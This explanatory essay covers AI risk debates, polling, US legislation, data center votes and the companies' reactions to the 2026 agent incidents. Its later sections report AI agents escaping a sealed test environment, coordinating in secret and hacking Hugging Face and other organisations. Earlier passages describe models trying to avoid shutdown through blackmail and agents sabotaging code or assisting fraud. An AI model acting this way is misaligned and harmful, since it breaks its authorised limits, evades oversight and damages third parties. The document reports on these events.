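*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer demonstrations, in which frontier models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled material and coached whistleblowers. One of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, so at least some people there think such experiments are worth doing.

No demonstration can remove doubt about whether much stronger AI systems would behave the same way. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first. Any warning would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could deny that it revealed anything about stronger ones. They could also interpret the warning as support for what they already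 wanted. If a terrorist used AI to make a devastating bioweapon, for example, AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and ask to move faster on defenses against pandemics.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

Perhaps people would agree if they spent long enough on the evidence together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out in April and May 2023, before any of these experiments, by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

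The 11 skeptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two experts on AI risk. The 11 concerned participants were all experts on AI risk, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the participants read, debated online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

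| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, population collapse or widespread misery because of AI, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

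The skeptics and the concerned group each moved about a fifth of their starting estimate toward the other side, which left the concerned group's estimate more than 150 times the skeptics'. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. Each side could summarize the other's case well, and nearly everyone expected powerful AI by 2100, so neither misunderstanding nor disbelief in powerful AI explains the gap. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult even for a very capable machine. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

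The institute asked both camps to suggest questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding. But the researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The skeptics also cared most about evidence on lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned group cared most about evidence on progress in alignment research.

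The blackmail study provided only part of the evidence the skeptics asked for. It showed models trying to avoid shutdown, but the setting was a fictional company, and the study did not test whether the models could have succeeded. The agent incidents of 2026, which happened outside the laboratory, come closer to what the skeptics asked for.

Both camps also thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds. This somewhat supports the common-knowledge explanation, since people who take cues from colleagues may all wait for one another to go first.

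According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated short-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. This need not change anyone's estimate of extinction risk, because the 2023 participants did not treat most progress in capabilities as a strong reason to update. But it weakens the assumption of slow change behind a date like 2450.

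Small shifts in belief are common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

### Bias or reasonable distrust?

One reason people may dismiss a demonstration is motivated skepticism, the stricter scrutiny of unwelcome evidence. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* notes that researchers have found motivated reasoning on subjects from capital punishment to nanotechnology. *Their Economy and Our Health* cites work by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which both Democrats and Republicans disparaged the other side's arguments and looked for support for their own.

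Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, argued that people often reason this way to protect their standing in a group. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose them friends. In a 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues found that the Americans with the most scientific knowledge and numerical skill were the most divided over climate risk. If these skills help people defend their group's position, better evidence may not lead them to agree.

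James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out in 2019 that someone who sincerely wants the truth will also give less weight to evidence from a source they distrust. Two such people can see the same study and still disagree widely, so their disagreement does not show that either is biased.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then a company publishes an alarming result. If they think the company would publish it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, their estimate should rise to 50%. If they instead put the second figure at 80%, their estimate should rise only to about 11%. Both estimates are reasonable given what the person believes about the company.

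*Reasoning about climate change* supports this reading with an experiment that varied how much people deliberated over climate arguments. Once the analysis accounted for what people already believed about climate change, deliberation made their judgments fit those beliefs better and no longer made them rely more on their party. But those beliefs may have come from the party, so the finding does not show that everyone reasoned without bias.

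### Are company warnings marketing?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was spreading fear to win rules that burden smaller competitors. An earlier editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, had claimed that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The two critics disagreed about whether such talk helps companies get regulation or avoid it.

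Motivated skepticism could explain Sacks's charge, since he opposed state AI laws and the warnings supported them, but he also had grounds for distrust. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) observes that AI companies have warned of extraordinary danger for years while their business has grown. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reposted a remark that a member of Anthropic's alignment team had made to a journalist. The team member said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". Readers of that remark can reasonably suspect that the team went looking for a vivid story.

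However, the motive does not make the reported rates wrong, and Anthropic published its code so that others could check them. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, also counts against the capture theory because it puts its main duties only on large companies. *Big bang, low bar* argues instead that when a possible harm is this large, people should need little evidence to take it seriously. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not help in deciding how far to trust a company's account.

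Checking for consistency is a better way to tell bias from distrust. Someone who distrusts Anthropic should be equally wary of its blackmail results and of its perfect scores after retraining. Dismissing only the first as marketing, or only the second as public relations, suggests bias. Researchers can be biased too. Summerfield and colleagues warn that much of the scheming literature comes from a small, close-knit community that already expects very powerful AI soon. A commenter on the forecasting project argued that if the concerned camp is right, its members are among the most important people in history, which gives them a reason to keep believing it. Forecasters who built their reputations on predicting slow change also have a reason to keep their view.

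### When one lab warns another

Distrust is likely to be strongest between competitors. In the worked game, a developer is better off if its rival paces, whether the loss from a catastrophe is 5 or 20. It therefore gains by persuading the rival that the danger is large even when it is small. A rival that understands this will discount the warning.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examines this problem for two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

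The model has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which the labs fear losing their position and so require too high a level of risk before they act. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The second is that a lab can undermine its rival's trust in anything it shares if it discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence, presumably because an exaggeration would soon be discovered.

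Tan worried that a warning would change little even if everyone believed it. In the early-warning model, the rival may not believe it.

On this account, the blackmail study should have been fairly credible to other AI companies, which could run the published code on their own models. Policymakers, its intended audience, mostly could not check it and had to decide whether to trust Anthropic.

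## American opinion on AI and what lawmakers did with it

Voters could not check Anthropic's evidence any better than policymakers could, but by the autumn of 2026 most of them were worried about AI. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a September poll run with NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was that important, although President Trump gives this as his reason for opposing a slowdown.

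ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13. The Pulse of NH published ABC's account of the results as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Of those surveyed, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Asked about possible consequences, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would lead to human extinction. Two-thirds of respondents, and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, but 49% trusted neither party to handle it.

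### How firm the answers are

Other polls offered different choices and got somewhat different answers. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on September 20 and reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, let people say they were unsure. So did the poll in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), but a May poll by YouGov (2026) and the Economist apparently did not. Newsmax's *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026) reports the results of an NBC News poll, which ended on March 3 and asked 1,000 registered voters about the parties.

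| Subject | Poll (2026) | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 57% bad, 42% good |
| | Reuters/Ipsos, September | 39% negative, 11% positive, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Pace of development | Economist/YouGov, May | 71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slow |
| | Pew, February | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% unsure |
| Better party on AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 26% Democrats, 19% Republicans, 49% neither |
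| | NBC News, March | 19% Democrats, 20% Republicans, 33% neither, 24% both the same |

Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents took no position on AI's effect on society, so the 57% in the ABC poll probably includes many people with weak opinions. Support for slowing down looks firmer. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and only 13% said it would be bad, even though people could again decline to choose.

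The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, seem to have changed few minds. The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, though the comparison is rough because the pollsters were different. Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question in August and September, and the share calling AI's effect negative rose from 36% to 39%, which is within the normal sampling error for a poll of that size.

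Voters also weigh AI against other concerns. In an October NBC News poll, only 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, while cost of living ranked first, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The option named data centers, so it may have missed voters concerned about AI itself. In NBC's exit poll a few weeks later, 56% said AI and data centers were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The two results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major but rank only one first. Politicians take a fairly small risk when they ignore an issue that voters rank fifth or sixth.

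People also disagree about who should act. A December 2025 Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters favored careful development over rapid advancement. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

These polls measured what Americans think about AI but not what they think their neighbors believe, so they can't show whether people underestimate one another's concern, as they do with climate policy. Other people's concern would be harder to miss with AI, because 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some members of Congress knew that voters were concerned. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that AI was consistently among the top issues his voters raised with him.

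### The fight over state laws

Much of the argument in Congress has been about federal preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium, but the margin exaggerates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender, had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic. After she abandoned the deal and the moratorium was sure to lose, its supporters voted to remove it too. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

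In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year ban on state laws regulating the development of AI models in exchange for new federal safety rules. Mollenkamp, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, reports that developers with revenue above $500 million a year would have had to explain publicly how they handled catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Licensed outside auditors would have checked them twice a year, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

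The draft's audits went beyond California's SB 53, which requires none. Safety groups liked the audits but opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the floor for state laws into a ceiling. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the general effort but objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the leaders of two unions gave a "hard no" and that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a non-starter. In making these objections, hardly any of the critics denied that AI could cause a catastrophe.

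Supporters of federal preemption say companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel where Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He also thought inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states had acted because Congress had not. He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

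Schruers's argument is good where laws conflict, but weaker for the state laws on frontier models, which resemble one another and put their main duties on very large companies.

States kept passing such laws in 2026. California enacted two that summer, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither requires companies to be able to shut their models down, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have. Illinois legislators passed a transparency bill for the largest models in May. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious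 incidents within 72 hours. Trahan's office said the June draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of all three states. Mollenkamp notes that the draft did not distinguish federalizing the laws from preempting them.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

In September 2026 Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating an AI safety bill. People close to the talks told Semafor that the effort was largely prompted by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. They also said it was the only realistic chance to pass a safety law before the midterm elections. Within a week, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance was essentially gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no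 consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

On November 3 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities from January as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats who had taken a hard line against data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But voters disliked Trump's party for many reasons, and Reason, a magazine that supports data centers, notes that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer distinguished one candidate from another.

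A month later Congress still had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed dozens of AI bills and one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers had not agreed on a bill's core ideas, on preemption, or on whether the Senate should create an AI committee.

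The trade that Obernolte and Trahan proposed also broke down. They had turned the safety part of their draft into a bill called the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that would generally leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one. This met the safety groups' main objection, but Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November.

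Members of both parties were more eager to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that they hoped to add new export restrictions to the annual defense bill before the end of the year. A House committee had approved one such measure in January by 42 votes to 2. Legislators could not agree on how to restrain American developers but found it much easier to agree on restraining a rival, as the explanation based on a race between states would predict.

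The new majority will be limited in what it can pass. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. But Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked in a late November post quoted by VOA how many more warnings lawmakers needed, and said that a pause in advanced AI development "can't wait until 2027".

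Some opponents of regulation may be less committed than they appear. Phil Aroneanu, whose advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to halt frontier development, told the Associated Press that even people who say "let it rip" privately recognize that their position is untenable and will "break dramatically". If he is right, common knowledge could matter a great deal inside Congress, because each member may be waiting for others to act first. But Aroneanu's advocacy gives him a motive to believe this, and nobody has published a survey of what members privately think.

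### Why a majority may not get its way

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large ones. Suppose a safety law would cost five AI companies $100 million each and be worth $20 to each of about 270 million American adults. The public would gain $5.4 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. But each company would have good reason to spend millions of dollars fighting the law, while an adult who spent an afternoon writing to senators would stand to gain only $20, and would get that money without writing if other people's letters got the law passed.

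The theory fits AI only partly. If the danger is extinction, each person has far more than $20 at stake, although one letter still makes almost no difference to the outcome. The companies also disagree with one another. In September OpenAI urged congressional offices to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse. And in 2025 many technology companies wanted the moratorium on state laws but did not get it. Blocking a change in Congress is easier than making one. Opponents of preemption and opponents of federal safety rules have both blocked laws they opposed, but neither side has passed the law it wanted.

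The industry has money to spend on politics. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

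Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk spent $474 million on the 2026 midterms, a record for one donor in a single election. That money supported Republicans and conservative groups as well as pro-AI candidates, so not all of it counts as spending on AI policy. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that the pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their money into victories. The super PACs may still influence the winners, since a legislator with no strong views on AI has little reason to provoke a group that can finance an opponent. Election results can't show how often this happens.

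In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. After they controlled for the views of affluent Americans and organized interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no independent effect on whether a change was adopted. Changes that 80% of the public favored were adopted only about 43% of the time.

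Other political scientists dispute the first of these findings. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical model was likely to understate ordinary people's influence. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Such frequent agreement and so small an advantage make it hard to conclude that the rich alone decide policy.

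Views of AI may differ by class. In NBC's March poll, the share of all voters who viewed AI negatively was 20 points larger than the share who viewed it positively, while among upper-class voters the positive share was 2 points larger. If Gilens and Page are right that the rich have more influence on policy, this gap could affect policy on AI. But popular changes often fail whether or not they are right, and a federal safety law would be a large change.

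A law would also need somebody to enforce it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the federal government. Congress made up to $10 million available for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Britain's equivalent started with £100 million. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, though Congress would still have had to vote separately to provide the money. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more, but would have ended its powers after the three years. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal workers to enforce the rules, "it's just words on paper".

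CAISI's small budget results partly from the low priority Congress has given AI safety, so it does not by itself explain the lack of a law. The budget would matter more once a law passed, because even if a legislature approved a testing program quickly, finding and training people who can judge the most capable models would take years.

### Data centers, where the public did get its way

In the ABC poll, 66% of Americans opposed building new data centers in the country, and 72% opposed building one in their own community. These majorities are only slightly larger than the 64% who think AI is developing too fast, but they have had much more effect.

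On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). For the whole year, the count was 46 of 47 (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026, citing Ballotpedia). Ohio alone had 20 measures. Outright bans there won 76% of the vote in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

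That article's full headline wrongly says that all ten states voted to ban data centers. The measures were local, and many were fairly narrow. Some applied only to projects that draw more than 25 megawatts, and others applied only for a limited period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

Local opposition was already stopping data center projects before the election. In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a data center in Indianapolis shortly before the city council was due to vote on it. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. At the ballot box, the industry lost 40 of 41 votes. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group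 has an interest in a high figure, but the losses would be remarkable even if the spending advantage were much smaller.

Olson's theory helps explain the difference. Residents near a proposed site expect higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise, so each has a lot to lose, and they live close enough together to organize. The decision often belongs to a town council or to local voters, who can act without Congress or the president. Refusing a data center also benefits a town regardless of what other towns do, as in the version of the worked game where pacing is always the better choice. Common knowledge may have helped too, since people at a crowded public hearing can see how many others object. It is impossible to tell from the ballots how much of the effect came from common knowledge and how much from residents having so much at stake.

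Reason describes electricity prices as these voters' main concern. Many of them were not trying to slow AI down, although voters who think AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data center nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A local ban may only move the computing power elsewhere, because a company that loses in one town can try another. National Law Review expects owners of existing data centers to face less new competition and perhaps to charge higher rents, so they may even profit.

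## The 2026 agent incidents and the AI companies' response

Towns can refuse data centers, but AI companies decide how fast to improve their models. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company during a test, the closest thing yet to a fire alarm inside the industry. By mid-September, the heads of four competing developers had publicly agreed that progress should slow. The 2023 extinction statement had proposed no remedy, but this time the executives broadly agreed on one, so their companies' later behavior is better evidence of whether a lack of common knowledge had been holding back action.

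### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was meant to be closed, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

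Other companies had similar incidents. According to Anadolu Agency (2026), Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests since April. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. OpenAI had further incidents. In *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, the Turkish technology site Webtekno describes one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access during training and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. On September 30 METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted testimony to the US Senate about patterns in such incidents across the industry.

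One objection to the blackmail study doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the victim was a real company and no researcher had written the plot. But people could still interpret the attack in more than one way, as Yudkowsky had predicted of any AI event. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that the year's hacks may show either an uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence across the industry. People who see negligence will want better-sealed test environments, which companies can build without slowing down.

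Some readers also got a garbled account. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a misbehaving agent in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The incident was probably much closer to common knowledge among developers than among the public.

### What the companies' leaders said in September

Employees spoke out before their bosses did. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in early September and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Martin says that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly echoed him. The bosses soon adopted the phrase used in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees.

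Altman had meanwhile talked at an OpenAI staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to a September 11 Bloomberg report that Siddiqui (2026) relays in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) the next day, giving two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. The attack caused little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every developer to behave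 as if the incident had been its own.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its competitors.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
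- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said the first step was the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and he compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Hassabis expressed support. Musk posted "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later qualified this, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed. None of the three said how much his own company would slow down.

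### Was private concern becoming safe to voice?

The common-knowledge explanation predicts this kind of rush. The replies came too fast for three executives to have reconsidered the evidence, so they had probably been worried already. Altman more or less confirmed this in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, where he says that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He endorsed it publicly only after a competitor had.

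However, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already made their fear of AI public when they signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In January 2026 Amodei also published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" of civilization-scale damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Their admission in September that their own companies were going too fast was new.

Amodei attributes the change to new evidence. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares trying to align them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks extra time would be useful now because current models can act on their own and deceive people. If this account of his thinking is fair, he was not keeping quiet out of embarrassment.

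OpenAI had also acted without waiting for anyone's approval. On August 18, more than three weeks before Amodei's essay, it announced that it had paused part of its frontier training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules.

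The alarm probably gave executives both new evidence and cover for slowing down. The evidence explains why OpenAI slowed in August, but cover better explains why three rivals endorsed pacing within a day of one another in September.

### Pauses and releases

The companies held back some work and carried on with much of the rest.

| 2026 | Holding back | Carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run until August 28 | |
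| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI starts releasing GPT-6 Astra (September 3); Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22) |
| October | METR starts work inside Anthropic | Google starts releasing its Gemini 4 models; Anthropic files for a share listing (October 26) |
| November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 9); Google releases Gemini 4 Neon (November 18) |

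OpenAI gave up the most visible product. Reuters (2026) says in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This was real restraint, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions, and it would have faced much of the blame for another attack. It could therefore have made the same decision whatever its competitors believed.

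The September pause in training was broader. OpenAI says it came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Webtekno points out that security failures led directly to the pause, and that by December 1 it was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

Before the alarm, Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities, had said that it would stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The explanation based on a race between firms would predict this change even if nobody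 at Anthropic doubted the danger.

Other executives rejected a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied on September 15 that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that many developers use to train their models, also resisted the idea.

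Investors also had a lot at stake. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing share listings that would value them at over a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September statements. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Anthropic went ahead, and its shares began trading on November 19.

Martin thinks the companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. That description fits an assurance game better.

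### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, says that Anthropic had on its own delayed training its next model. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first long stage of training, from November to January to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

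The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that no incident prompted the delay, that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

This is the closest any company came in 2026 to stopping alone at real cost, which would count against the race between firms as an explanation. But outsiders can't easily check it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the skeptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The newsletter still argues that the company moved something, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement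 in a prospectus carries legal risk.

It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. In October, Amodei had claimed a larger sacrifice, writing that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its several-month lead.

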